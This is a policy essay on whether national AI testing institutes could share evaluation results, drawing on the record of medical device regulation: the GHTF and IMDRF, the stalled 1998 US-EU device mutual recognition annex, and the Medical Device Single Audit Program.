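# Whether international regulators can converge on shared AI evaluation standards: the record of medical device regulation

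## What regulators would have to agree on

Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI models, sometimes before the models go on sale. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test, for example, whether a model could help an attacker break into a computer network. This work takes specialists, computing power and access to the model, and few governments have enough of any of these. The other governments therefore need to know whether they can use the results of another country's tests.

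Medical device regulators have faced much the same question since the 1990s. Heart valves sold in Boston and Berlin may come from the same factory, and it seems wasteful for two sets of officials to inspect it separately. Regulators have tried mutual recognition treaties, a shared audit program and common definitions for medical software. The results have been uneven, and depended in good part on exactly what the regulators had agreed to share.

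### Four levels of agreement

Two neighbouring countries could agree at four levels on how to treat each other's drivers. At the lowest level, they share a vocabulary, so "heavy vehicle" means the same thing in both, for example any vehicle over 3.5 tonnes. At the second, they share a method, so examiners in both countries check eyesight by asking the driver to read a number plate from 20 metres. At the third, they share evidence. When a driver moves, the new country accepts the old country's eyesight result instead of repeating the test, but its own officials decide whether to issue a licence. At the highest level, they share a decision, so the old licence is valid in the new country.

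Each level requires more trust than the one below it. Sharing a vocabulary only requires officials to agree on a text. Sharing evidence requires them to believe that the foreign examiner was competent and honest. Sharing a decision also requires them to accept the foreign government's view of how good a driver's eyesight must be, which is a judgement about acceptable risk that careful measurement won't settle.

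The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators, explains the terms regulators use for ways of reaching these levels in its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026). *Convergence* means that requirements in different countries grow more alike over time because regulators choose to adopt the same guidance and standards, though their laws can stay different. *Harmonisation* is stricter and means that several jurisdictions adopt the same technical requirement. The IMDRF's example is the CE marking, which shows that a product meets European Union rules.

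Under *reliance*, a regulator gives "significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or a trusted institution, but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, for example, offers a shorter review for a device that a regulator on its list has already approved, if the intended use is essentially the same. It can still ask for more information, and it makes the final decision. This kind of agreement concerns evidence and needs no treaty. The other regulator often does not have to take part, because published decisions and the manufacturer's documents are enough.

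*Recognition* goes further because the regulator accepts the foreign decision itself, with little or no review of its own. Under a *mutual recognition* agreement, each side accepts specified assessments by the other side's bodies. The two sides share only evidence if the agreement covers just factory inspection reports, but they share decisions if it covers the certificates that allow a product onto the market.

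Regulators can rely on each other's decisions without harmonising their rules first. The IMDRF gives the example of a regulator with four risk classes that wants to rely on a regulator with three. It maps the classes onto each other, finds that the other regulator exempts low-risk devices from registration, and relies on the foreign decisions only for moderate-risk and high-risk devices. In another example, a regulator's law lets it recognise foreign audits of manufacturers but not foreign reviews of a product's technical documents, so it starts with the audits while it works on changing the law. Two countries can therefore be at the top level of reliance for one part of the process and well below it for another.

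### How a medical device reaches a market

Sticking plasters, wheelchairs, medical apps, body scanners and pacemakers are all medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that there are two million different kinds on the world market. No regulator could examine them all equally closely, so regulation starts by sorting them into risk classes. The United States has three classes, I to III. The European Union has four (I, IIa, IIb and III), based on the device's purpose and inherent risks.

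Next comes a review before sale, which is more demanding for the higher classes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a device passes. For most Class II devices, according to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, the manufacturer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, and may not sell it until the agency confirms this by letter. The trade calls this route the 510(k). Most Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to submit clinical data, and most Class I devices are exempt from review. The FDA has accredited 12 outside organisations to do the first review of 670 types of device, but they only recommend a decision, and the FDA must issue the final determination within 30 days.

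The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. The European Medicines Agency's *Medical devices* describes a system that the member states run by designating "notified bodies". These conformity assessment bodies are organisations, often private, that a government has authorised to check whether a product or its manufacturer meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and applies to it. If the assessment goes well, the notified body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer puts the CE marking on the device and can sell it in all 27 member states. In December 2025 the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the device regulation.

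How much a notified body examines depends on the device's class. Under the regulation's original 2017 text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, manufacturers of most class I devices declare conformity themselves. For class IIa, the notified body checks the technical documents of at least one representative device in each category. For class IIb, it checks at least one per generic group, but must assess most implants individually. It must also assess every class III device individually. For most class III implants, it must consult an expert panel and justify any departure from the panel's advice.

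A regulator in another country that wanted to accept both American and European approvals would thus have to trust a federal agency and any of several dozen organisations, which different national authorities supervise.

A sound design does not guarantee that every unit is made correctly, so auditors also have to check the manufacturer's quality management system, which is its documented procedures for design, production and the correction of faults. The international standard for these systems is ISO 13485. A new FDA regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporates it, so American inspectors and European auditors now start from the same text. The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one audit of a manufacturer serve several regulators, but it does not cover the review of the product.

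Monitoring continues after the sale. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA any deaths and serious injuries their device may have contributed to, as well as certain malfunctions. In the EU, certificates last at most five years. The notified body can require follow-up studies on patients, and it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements and does not correct the problem in time.

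The EU is now revising this law. The Commission's proposal keeps the notified bodies, simplifies the rules around them, and adds a section on international cooperation to promote convergence and reliance. Most member states welcome this aim but also want the Council's prerogatives respected, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027.

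### The GHTF and the IMDRF

Organised work to align these systems began in September 1992, when officials and industry representatives from the European Union, the United States, Canada and Japan met in Nice. According to IMDRF's *GHTF History*, the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF) first met in January 1993, and Australia joined that November. Regulators and manufacturers ran it together. Its study groups compared national programs, reviewed manufacturing requirements and drafted guidance on auditing.

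The GHTF's early work went slowly, partly because it had no procedure for consulting on documents or approving them. By a conference in Sydney in February 1998, its study groups had several documents ready, including one on the essential principles of safety and performance for devices, but the task force could not distribute them without such a procedure. The American delegates drafted one, which other members found too prescriptive. The GHTF accepted a set of procedures in September 2000, more than seven years after its first meeting.

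In 2011 the GHTF's founding regulators decided to continue without industry as a full member. *Members Only* (2011), in the trade magazine MPO, reported that the decision surprised manufacturers. A GHTF spokesperson told the magazine that the founders thought a regulator-led body would be better at streamlining the process and cutting the time to market. That October, regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan and the United States met in Ottawa with the World Health Organization to set up the IMDRF. Its founding statement (2011) limited the management committee to regulatory officials. The GHTF disbanded the following year. *GHTF Says Final Goodbyes, Shutters Website* (Gaffney, 2012) calls the GHTF arguably the most successful attempt at harmonising device standards. Regulators still build on its documents. The IMDRF opened a category of affiliate membership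 in 2023 and, by its own count (2025), grew from 17 members in 2021 to 47 in 2025.

The IMDRF has no authority over any of these members. Under its terms of reference (2024), the management committee decides by consensus, without voting, and a member may opt out of implementing a decision in exceptional cases. The IMDRF's technical documents are voluntary, and the last of their seven stages, implementation, is at each regulator's discretion.

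The IMDRF's implementation report (2026) collects regulators' own assessments of their progress, which varies a lot from document to document. Of the 14 regulators in the report, 11 fully follow the common codes for describing adverse events and the other three follow them in part. A common table of contents for manufacturers' submissions on diagnostic tests has been adopted less widely. Brazil, Canada, China, Singapore and the United States have implemented it, while the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have not. The likely reason is that a regulator can add a set of codes to its incident reports without much trouble, but a new submission format changes a procedure that every applicant has to go through.

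### What an evaluation of a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. Reviewers can ask whether a medical device is safe for its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose, so evaluators have to choose the question themselves.

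To test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, evaluators first write tasks with a checkable outcome, such as forty practice networks, each with a hidden file that only a successful intruder could read. They give the model tools such as a command line, write its instructions, and limit its time and the amount of text it may produce. Poor instructions or missing tools make a model look weaker than it is, so evaluators adjust these settings until the test shows what the model can do, a process they call capability elicitation. The model tries each task several times because its responses vary. A program or a human grader marks each attempt, and the evaluators combine the marks into a score, usually presented next to a comparison such as an earlier model or a human expert.

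The rule for combining the marks can greatly change the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of its attempts. One institute reports the average success rate, which is 20%. A second gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures correctly describe the same model, but an official who saw only the two numbers would reasonably conclude that the institutes had tested different things.

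Published findings are often a further step away from the raw scores. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that companies keep on their own servers. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This comparison helps governments judge how long they have to prepare for a new capability. But before relying on it, a foreign official would want to know which tasks AISI used, how many attempts it allowed and how hard it tried to draw out each model's best performance.

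### The institutes that run the tests

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

Its American counterpart has changed names twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under that name it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models, and NIST planned for it to work with the British institute on suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would keep its work on testing and guidance but would now support the Trump administration's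 light-touch approach to regulation. It is now listed on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as CAISI, and they provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The United Kingdom and the United States belong to an international network formed in November 2024, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations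 driven forward*, is to build internationally recognised approaches to measuring advanced AI. Members have already run several joint tests.

AISI and CAISI test models, but developers do not need approval from either before release, and CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary. By contrast, when the FDA reviews a Class II device, the manufacturer cannot sell it without a letter from the agency. The AI institutes produce findings, which they may give to the developer, to officials or to the public. If Britain's AISI shares a finding with American officials, there is no approval for them to recognise. They can treat the finding as evidence, and what they do with it depends on American law.

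## The 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the United States and the European Union

In 1998 the United States and the European Union signed an agreement to use each other's assessments of medical devices. The device part never came into operation. The agreement also covered radio equipment, pleasure boats and medicine factories, and some of those parts worked, one after a delay of almost twenty years. Because the same two parties signed every part on the same day, comparing them gives a fairly good idea of what went wrong with devices.

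The FDA began talks with the European Commission in 1988, according to *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998), the rule that wrote the agreement into American regulations. The agency had few inspectors for foreign factories and wanted to make better use of them.

### What each side agreed to accept

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States has a general framework and six annexes. The annexes cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a product's emissions disturb other equipment), electrical safety, recreational craft, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices.

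The United States agreed to accept European bodies' checks that products met American rules, and the European Union agreed to accept American bodies' checks against European rules. A European manufacturer still had to meet both sets of requirements, but one European body could check both. The agreement did not make the two sets of rules equivalent or require either side to accept the other's standards. Under Article 4, approval on one side did not mean approval on the other, though the agreement's title suggests it would.

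The device annex mainly covered inspection reports on manufacturers' quality management systems and evaluation reports on the products themselves. Inspection reports could cover any device that both sides regulated, but evaluation reports could cover only listed devices of low and medium risk. The list initially consisted of the Class I devices that needed a review before sale in the United States and 42 Class II products, according to The Gray Sheet's *U.S./EU Device MRA to Include 42 Class II Devices Initially*. A European body could therefore in principle inspect a pacemaker factory for the FDA but not evaluate the pacemaker. The two sides also agreed to warn each other of recalls and confirmed faults.

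### One glove maker's route to the American market

Suppose a small German company makes latex examination gloves and wants to sell them in the United States. These gloves were on the treaty's first product list. Normally the company would send its application straight to the FDA. FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000), a draft that the agency wrote jointly with the Commission, sets out the alternative:

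1. The German authorities choose a German assessment body and propose it to the FDA. They attach a checklist, a short summary report and evidence that the body knows American law, FDA guidance and the standards the FDA recognises. The FDA confirms the body or gives documented reasons for rejecting it.
2. The glove company picks a confirmed body and hires it.
3. The body carries out the 510(k) review of the gloves under American rules. It sends its report to the FDA.
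4. The FDA reviews the report, endorses it if it finds no serious problem, and issues the clearance letter itself.

The body could also inspect the factory against American quality rules and send the FDA a report, which the FDA would "normally" endorse too. If the report was inconsistent, or if faults had turned up in gloves already on sale, the agency could ask for an explanation and then for a new inspection. If that did not settle the matter, it could send its own inspectors. Under the agreement, either side could still ban or recall a product it thought dangerous, as long as it told the other side within fifteen days.

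The process was slightly different for American devices going to Europe. An American manufacturer would hire an American body to examine its device against European rules, and that body would send its report to a European notified body of the manufacturer's choice, which would review it and issue the certificate. The notified body could also have done the whole examination itself, so it is not obvious why an American company would pay for both bodies' work.

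Despite its name, this agreement ranks as evidence sharing on the four-level scale. The EU's agreement with Switzerland, whose device laws matched the EU's, went further. Lee-Makiyama, in *Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector*, argues that the American agreement's only advantage for European manufacturers was that they could apply to a nearby body instead of the FDA.

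### Three years to build confidence

Negotiators finished the text on 20 June 1997, and officials signed it in London on 18 May 1998. The agreement took effect on 1 December 1998 and the device annex on 7 December. The annex began with a three-year transition, during which neither side had to endorse any device reports. Early drafts had no transition, and the FDA feared that they would not protect American consumers. The agency later described Europe's acceptance of one as one of the keys to getting the negotiations moving again.

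The annex called the work of this period "confidence building". Each side would hold seminars on its own rules, train the other's assessors and watch them carry out inspections. In the last six months the two sides would decide together which bodies were good enough, and both had to agree on every body. A body passed if it had submitted "a sufficient number of adequate reports", but the annex gave no number.

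The FDA arranged joint inspections in Europe by contacting manufacturers it planned to inspect, usually two or three months ahead, and offering them the chance to involve a European body. A willing manufacturer chose a body and signed a contract with it. The FDA also invited the national authority that had proposed the body to attend as an observer. The inspection counted for regulatory purposes, so the manufacturer did not have to go through it twice.

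The two sides were still arguing over the plan in the summer of 2000, more than halfway through the three years. The draft of 29 June was the seventh version, and the FDA had not accepted the Commission's latest edits. The differences look minor. The FDA wanted to restore a deleted definition, add consumer representatives to the stakeholder meetings, and promise twelve weeks' notice of training courses only where possible. It had earlier insisted that each European body pledge to send three auditors for training, but it dropped that demand, according to *FDA reduces training requirements for European CABs under new written procedures* in the device trade publication Clinica.

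The transition was due to end in December 2001, but neither side was ready to list a single body, and the annex could not start until each had a substantial number listed. On 30 November 2001, the treaty's Joint Committee therefore extended the transition by 24 months. Clinica's *Two-year delay for EU-US MRA (mutual recognition agreement)?* attributed the delay to "a series of delays and disputes" over the confidence-building work.

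FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written with the Commission and NIST, describes what the two sides did in the following year. The FDA confirmed that two European bodies met its criteria, SGS Yarsley in Britain in January and TÜV Product Service in Germany in July. One auditor from a European body and two officials from European authorities attended training courses that the FDA sponsored in London. FDA inspectors and European auditors carried out six joint audits, and SGS Yarsley did two inspections on its own.

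Six joint audits a year is very few for an agreement between two economies of this size. If each body needed three joint audits to demonstrate its competence, and ten bodies would have been a substantial number, the European side alone would have taken five years at that rate.

The American side was further behind. In September 2002 FDA officials went to Brussels to discuss what qualifications the Europeans expected of American bodies. In November, almost four years after the annex took effect, the agency was still asking those bodies about their legal status, staff and management.

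Lack of money was part of the problem, because the FDA had no extra funding for the agreement and had to pay the start-up costs from its existing budget. One commenter on the 1998 rule warned that too few resources would endanger the whole scheme. The agency agreed and said it would do what its resources allowed.

### How the device annex went dormant

The extension ran out at the end of 2003. A year later, Clinica's *US/EU MRA* reported a stalemate, which the Commission had promised to analyse. Clinica's *EU/US to relaunch MRA (mutual recognition agreement), but hurdles remain* reported that the two sides had also agreed that the annex should take effect by mid-2006, but they missed that date.

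The United States and European Commission's *Joint Report on the Roadmap for US-EU Regulatory Cooperation* (2007) is the last official statement on the device annex from that period. It records that experts from the two sides "resumed discussions on resolving the status" of the annex in spring 2007. The discussions led only to an exchange of letters between FDA and the Commission on 2 July 2007 about sharing information on devices (FDA 2007). The Commission specified in its reply, included in FDA's *European Union* (2007), that the cooperation created no legal obligations.

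The annex had no operational period because the parties never completed the list of approved bodies that would have started one. It therefore has no exact lapse date, and the end of 2003 is the most sensible date for when it fell dormant. Neither side seems to have formally ended it, and the treaty's termination terms may partly explain why. Either party could terminate one annex with six months' notice, but the whole agreement would end if the two then failed to agree on amendments to save the other annexes. Leaving the unused annex in place avoided that risk.

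The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Reports* (2020) still contained the agreement's device provisions in April 2020, with four of the appendices marked "reserved", which means blank. When Britain left the EU, it signed its own agreement with the United States to keep the parts that were in use. The British government's summary, *UK-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement*, lists electromagnetic compatibility, telecommunications equipment and the manufacture of medicines, but not medical devices.

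### The annexes that worked

Britain's list is also the best short guide to which other annexes became operational. It omits electrical safety and recreational craft, although the recreational craft annex may have worked for a time, since a parallel treaty, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and the EEA EFTA States (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), includes one. In 2007 the United States and the EU were also preparing to add products to a separate recognition agreement on marine equipment. They were evidently able to make recognition work for some products.

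The table compares the device annex with the two most useful cases.

| | Telecommunications equipment | Medicines | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Designated testing and certification bodies | National medicines inspectorates | Designated bodies, often private |
| What they assess | The product | The factory | The factory, and some lower-risk products |
| What the importing side does | Recognises the result with no further assessment | Normally endorses the report | Normally endorses the report, but keeps the final decision on the product |
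| Planned transition | Two years | Three years | Three years |
| Outcome | Operational | Stalled, then renegotiated in 2017 and operational | Never operational |

Even during the transition, the telecommunications annex required each side to accept and evaluate test reports from the other's designated bodies, and to approve or reject the product within six weeks. Officials could therefore build confidence through their ordinary work. The device annex set no such deadline for its transition, and much of its confidence building consisted of special events that someone had to organise and pay for.

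The medicines annex is the most instructive because it failed at first but later worked. Inspections of medicine factories check good manufacturing practice, such as whether the production line is clean and each batch contains the right dose. In 1998 the two sides planned a transition in which they would judge whether each other's regulatory systems were equivalent, before endorsing each other's inspection reports. That transition did not lead to recognition either.

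But the medicines regulators kept working together. They signed a confidentiality arrangement in September 2003, as FDA's *Extension of Confidentiality Arrangement* records, and later extended it. In the year before the 2007 joint report, American and European experts had more than 800 exchanges on almost 200 topics and nearly 20 staff visits.

In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which explicitly allowed the FDA to recognise a foreign government's inspections if it judged that the government's inspectors could meet American requirements. From 2014 FDA staff observed the audits that European countries carry out on each other's inspectorates. The United States and the European Union signed a revised annex in 2017, and the FDA recognised the first eight countries that November. By July 2019 it had recognised all 28 countries that were then EU members.

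The agreement expanded to include veterinary medicines in 2023 (EMA, 2023). American and European authorities can now rely on each other's factory inspections for some types of medicine. Each side still decides for itself whether a medicine may go on sale.

### Why devices failed where medicines succeeded

A lack of legal authority is a weak explanation for what happened to devices, because the FDA already had a statute that covered them. In its proposed rule, FDA (1998) cited section 803(b) of the federal drug and device act, which authorises agreements with foreign countries on devices and encourages mutual recognition of manufacturing rules. The 2012 act probably did help with medicines, but devices had a legal basis from the start and still made no progress. The law did make the product half of the annex less valuable. The FDA insisted that it had to keep the final decision on every 510(k)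 as a matter of law and policy, and the negotiators could finish only once the European side accepted this.

Confidentiality does not explain much more. Regulators need to protect trade secrets before they can exchange inspection reports, and device officials got their information-sharing letters almost four years after their colleagues in medicines. But Clinica's *US and EU reach agreement on MRA (Mutual Recognition Agreement) privacy* reported that the two sides had cleared the privacy obstacle to the device agreement, and the annex still did not start. Medicines needed another fourteen years after 2003.

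Trust in private assessors is a much more plausible explanation. According to the FDA's inspection manual (FDA, 2008), the medicines annex relied on the equivalence of national authorities, while the device annex relied on inspections by non-government firms that those authorities recognised. Consumer groups on both sides of the Atlantic objected. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) called it unacceptable to shift a regulator's duties to private entities in another country. The trade magazine MD+DI contrasted the FDA's public support for the device annex with the private doubts of many of its staff.

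The assessors' private status can't be the full explanation. The telecommunications annex used designated outside bodies and worked. The FDA was running a domestic pilot in which outside firms reviewed simple devices, and the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a later and narrower attempt at the same goal, also relies on private auditors. The stakes probably matter too, since a badly inspected device factory can injure patients, while a wrongly approved cordless phone may cause radio interference.

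The number of assessors also matters. For medicines, the FDA had to learn the inspection systems of 28 countries, and European governments were already auditing those systems. For devices, it had to vet private firms one at a time on their knowledge of American rules, while other governments supervised those firms. American inspectors and European auditors also did not yet share a quality standard.

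Canada's experience supports this reading. The EU signed a similar agreement with Canada in May 1998, with an eighteen-month confidence-building period in its device annex. Medtech Insight's *EU - Canada MRA (mutual recognition agreement) delayed* reported that neither party was ready to go ahead when the period ended. The FDA had no part in that agreement, so its budget and its staff's private doubts cannot explain the delay.

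The evidence on unequal gains is thinner. European companies suspected American motives, and Clinica's *European industry fears the US is playing a cat and mouse game* suggested that US regulators may have had strategic reasons for agreeing in 1996 to include devices in the talks. Lee-Makiyama's trade figures, from about a decade after the annex stalled, give both sides a reason to want it. The United States took 41% of EU device exports, and almost half of American device exports went to Europe.

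The agreement probably benefited Europe more than the United States. Some 95% of Europe's nearly 25,000 device companies had fewer than 250 employees, and small firms have the most trouble dealing with a distant regulator. American companies could already hire European notified bodies directly. This imbalance may help explain why the FDA, which was responsible for choosing the American bodies, was still collecting basic facts about them in late 2002, though a staff shortage would have caused the same delay.

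Industry showed only moderate interest in the agreement. Most manufacturers who commented on the 1998 rule supported it, but the FDA heard from only 14 commenters. One commenter said the agreement would be worth having only if the number of repeated inspections fell. The FDA replied that there would be other benefits too, and elsewhere in the same document it said the agreement "may or may not" replace some of its inspections. A European industry delegate later said companies would be more interested if the list of eligible products grew faster, according to Medtech Insight's *MRA (mutual recognition agreement) product list builds slowly*.

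This left the device annex stuck. Manufacturers had little reason to volunteer for joint audits until the agreement offered them more, and the regulators would not offer more until they had seen enough joint audits. For medicines, the FDA did not have to wait for volunteers, because it could learn what it needed by watching the checks that European governments were already doing on each other's inspectors.

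## One audit for several regulators: the Medical Device Single Audit Program

Regulators tried again in 2012, with a narrower aim than that of the 1998 device annex. Australia, Brazil, Canada and the United States signed a statement of cooperation on factory audits that year, according to Bouchra's *Medical Device Single Audit Program*, and Japan joined in 2015. Their Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) covers only a manufacturer's quality management system, and no regulator has to accept the auditors' conclusions.

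### How regulators choose and watch the auditors

The auditors work for private firms, which the program calls auditing organisations. Health Canada's list of them includes BSI, DEKRA and DNV, which certify companies in many industries. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes how a firm qualifies. It must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, and two sets of requirements from the IMDRF. Officials from the participating regulators check its documents, visit its head office and then watch it audit three manufacturers. During these witnessed audits, the officials may not coach the auditors or collect information for them, because they are there to assess the auditors, not the factory.

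Regulators assess each auditing organisation every year of a four-year recognition cycle. They grade the faults they find and, under IMDRF rules, can revoke the organisation's recognition.

The program's governing council, where each of the five regulators has a seat, recognizes audit firms for all five countries at once. A firm can't apply for Japan alone, for example, and it has to show that it knows every member's rules. Brazil still publishes its own resolution for each firm in its national gazette, but with the same dates as the council's letter.

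Regulators save a lot of work by vetting auditing organisations together. The program had 15 of these organisations in March 2026. If regulators watch three audits per organisation, they need to attend 45 audits in total, instead of the 225 that five regulators would have had to attend if each had vetted all 15 separately.

Manufacturers choose and pay their auditing organisation and could move to a competitor, so the auditor has some reason to go easy on them. This arrangement also raises questions about the outside auditors of AI companies. The program's main protection is continuing supervision of the auditing organisations by regulators, who also see the audit reports.

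### What the auditors do

Every auditor follows the same public manual, the *Audit Approach*. It sets the order in which auditors examine a company's processes, such as purchasing, design and production, and breaks each process into tasks. Each task refers to a clause of ISO 13485 and to any matching national rules. For injury reporting, for example, auditors check the general requirement in ISO 13485 and then the rules of each country where the company sells.

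If the company sells in any of the five member countries, the audit has to cover that country's rules, according to *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026). The company cannot leave a country out to make the audit easier.

A full audit starts a three-year cycle. Shorter surveillance audits follow in each of the next two years, and then the auditors do another full audit. A common formula sets how long each audit should take, based on the number of tasks that apply to the site.

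### Grading one finding

A regulator reading a foreign auditor's report needs to know how serious each fault is. Auditors traditionally called faults "major" or "minor", a distinction the GHTF considered too crude for exchanging information between countries. The GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012) replaced these labels with grades from 1 to 5, and MDSAP uses a slightly revised version.

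One of the GHTF's worked examples concerns a manufacturer with a written procedure for controlling its suppliers. A supplier changed a specification without the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer shipped a product that did not conform. Auditors had already found a fault under the same clause the year before. Under the current rules, in FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), the auditor would grade the new finding as follows:

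1. **Base score: 3.** Faults in design, purchasing, production and similar areas start at 3 because they directly affect the device. Faults in areas such as general documentation and training start at 1.
2. **Repeated fault: add 1.** An audit within the previous three years found a fault under the same clause.
3. **No written procedure and no proper practice: add 0.** The company did not follow its procedure, but it had one. This rule adds a point only if both are missing. In the 2012 version, the lack of a written procedure was enough.
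4. **Faulty product released: add 1.** The product had left the company's control.

The total is 5, the highest possible grade. If all the rules had applied, the sum would have been 6, which the auditor would also record as 5.

This grade requires the auditing organisation to notify the regulators within five working days of the end of the audit. It has 45 calendar days from the same date to send the complete report, instead of the usual 90, according to FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022). The manufacturer has one month to give the auditors its full response.

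If the manufacturer had caught the faulty product before shipping it, the grade would have been 4. Grade 4s trigger an early notice only if there are at least three, or if the auditors find a public health threat, fraud or counterfeit products.

Auditors have little room to disagree about the arithmetic, but they can disagree about which clause applies. The guidelines describe a manufacturer that reports an injury to Canada and the United States but not to Australia, because its procedure does not mention Australia. An auditor could treat this as a gap in the documents, which starts at 1, or as a failure to report to a regulator, which starts at 3. Under the guidelines, the auditor should choose the reporting clause because safety is at stake. Some cases have no model answer. In its *Workshop* slides on grading, for example, FDA asked participants what to do when nobody can establish afterward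 whether a released device conformed.

The form sent to the regulators has no overall grade for the audit. The GHTF left it out so that each regulator could assess the findings according to its own needs.

### What each regulator does with the report

The table shows how the five members use an audit, mostly according to the FDA's answers to frequently asked questions.

| Regulator | What it uses | What the audit does there | Main limits |
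|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Report and certificate | Counts as part of the evidence for putting a device on the market | The audit must have covered Australian rules, and some devices are excluded |
| Brazil | Report | Can replace Brazil's own inspection before it issues the manufacturing certificate that class III and IV devices need | Not if Brazil's last inspection of the manufacturer was unsatisfactory |
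| Canada | Certificate | Is a condition for a class II, III or IV device licence | Canada accepts no other kind of quality certificate for these licences |
| Japan | Report | Can replace an on-site inspection and much of the paperwork | Not for sites that make devices from human or animal tissue, or radioactive diagnostic tests |
| United States | Report | Can replace a routine FDA inspection | Not for inspections prompted by a suspected problem or linked to premarket approval |

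Canada gives the auditor's decision the most weight. The other regulators read the audit report and draw their own conclusions, but a Canadian licence depends on the certificate, and only the auditing organisation decides whether to issue it. Health Canada still decides whether to grant the licence. On the four-level scale, regulators in MDSAP share evidence, and Canada goes a step towards sharing a decision, although the decision it accepts comes from a private firm rather than another government.

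The FDA is more cautious. It still conducts its own premarket approval inspections, which concern most of the riskiest devices, and its follow-up inspections after earlier violations. Devices that include a drug or a biological substance also still need an FDA inspection. On its current program page, *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the FDA says only that it "may continue to accept" the reports in place of routine inspections.

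The FDA also uses the reports to find problems. An audit report can lead the agency to send its own inspectors or to place a manufacturer's products on import alert. The FDA may also close a warning letter or lift an import alert if a report shows that the company has corrected general manufacturing faults. When a whistleblower complains about a participating company, the FDA can ask the auditing organisation to look into it. The FDA's Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker described American practice at an IMDRF workshop in March 2026, where Ishibashi (2026) explained the program from Japan's side in a talk titled *Using MDSAP in reliance*.

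In 2025, participating firms supplied 37% of device shipments entering the United States, counted by line on the import documents, and 59% of those in the highest risk class. The audits gave the FDA information about these firms without it having to send its own staff abroad.

### Affiliates and observers

Countries can also use the audits without becoming full members. Eight regulators are affiliates: Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. Affiliates take no part in the program's decisions. They can see which sites participate, but they have to ask the manufacturer for the report. Each year they tell the council how they have used the audits.

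South Korea is an MDSAP affiliate, and its regulator waives its on-site inspection and reviews documents instead if the manufacturer submits an MDSAP report. It did this for 40 initial audits in 2025. It still inspects the site if the report contains one grade 5 finding or at least two grade 4 findings. This is stricter than the program's own threshold for early notice, which requires three grade 4 findings. The common grading scale makes it easy to set different thresholds.

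As official observers, the EU, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization can attend meetings and suggest changes, but the five members make the final decisions. Observers do not use the audits to replace or supplement their own procedures, except that the World Health Organization may shorten or waive inspections for its diagnostics program based on an MDSAP audit.

### The pilot and the test it dropped

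The five regulators ran a pilot from January 2014 to December 2016 to test whether a single audit could meet all their needs. All 13 private auditing firms in the pilot already audited manufacturers for Health Canada under an older scheme. The first audit took place in September 2014. In November 2015, Brazil issued its first certificate based on an MDSAP report, and a Canadian licence followed in January 2016, according to AFDO (2016).

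FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) compares the pilot's results with targets the regulators had set in advance. The clearest success was that 88% of 108 sampled reports followed the program's requirements, against a target of 70%. Eleven of the 13 firms had permission to do audits by the end of the pilot, and they served about 95% of Canada's roughly 3,300 licensed manufacturers in the higher-risk classes.

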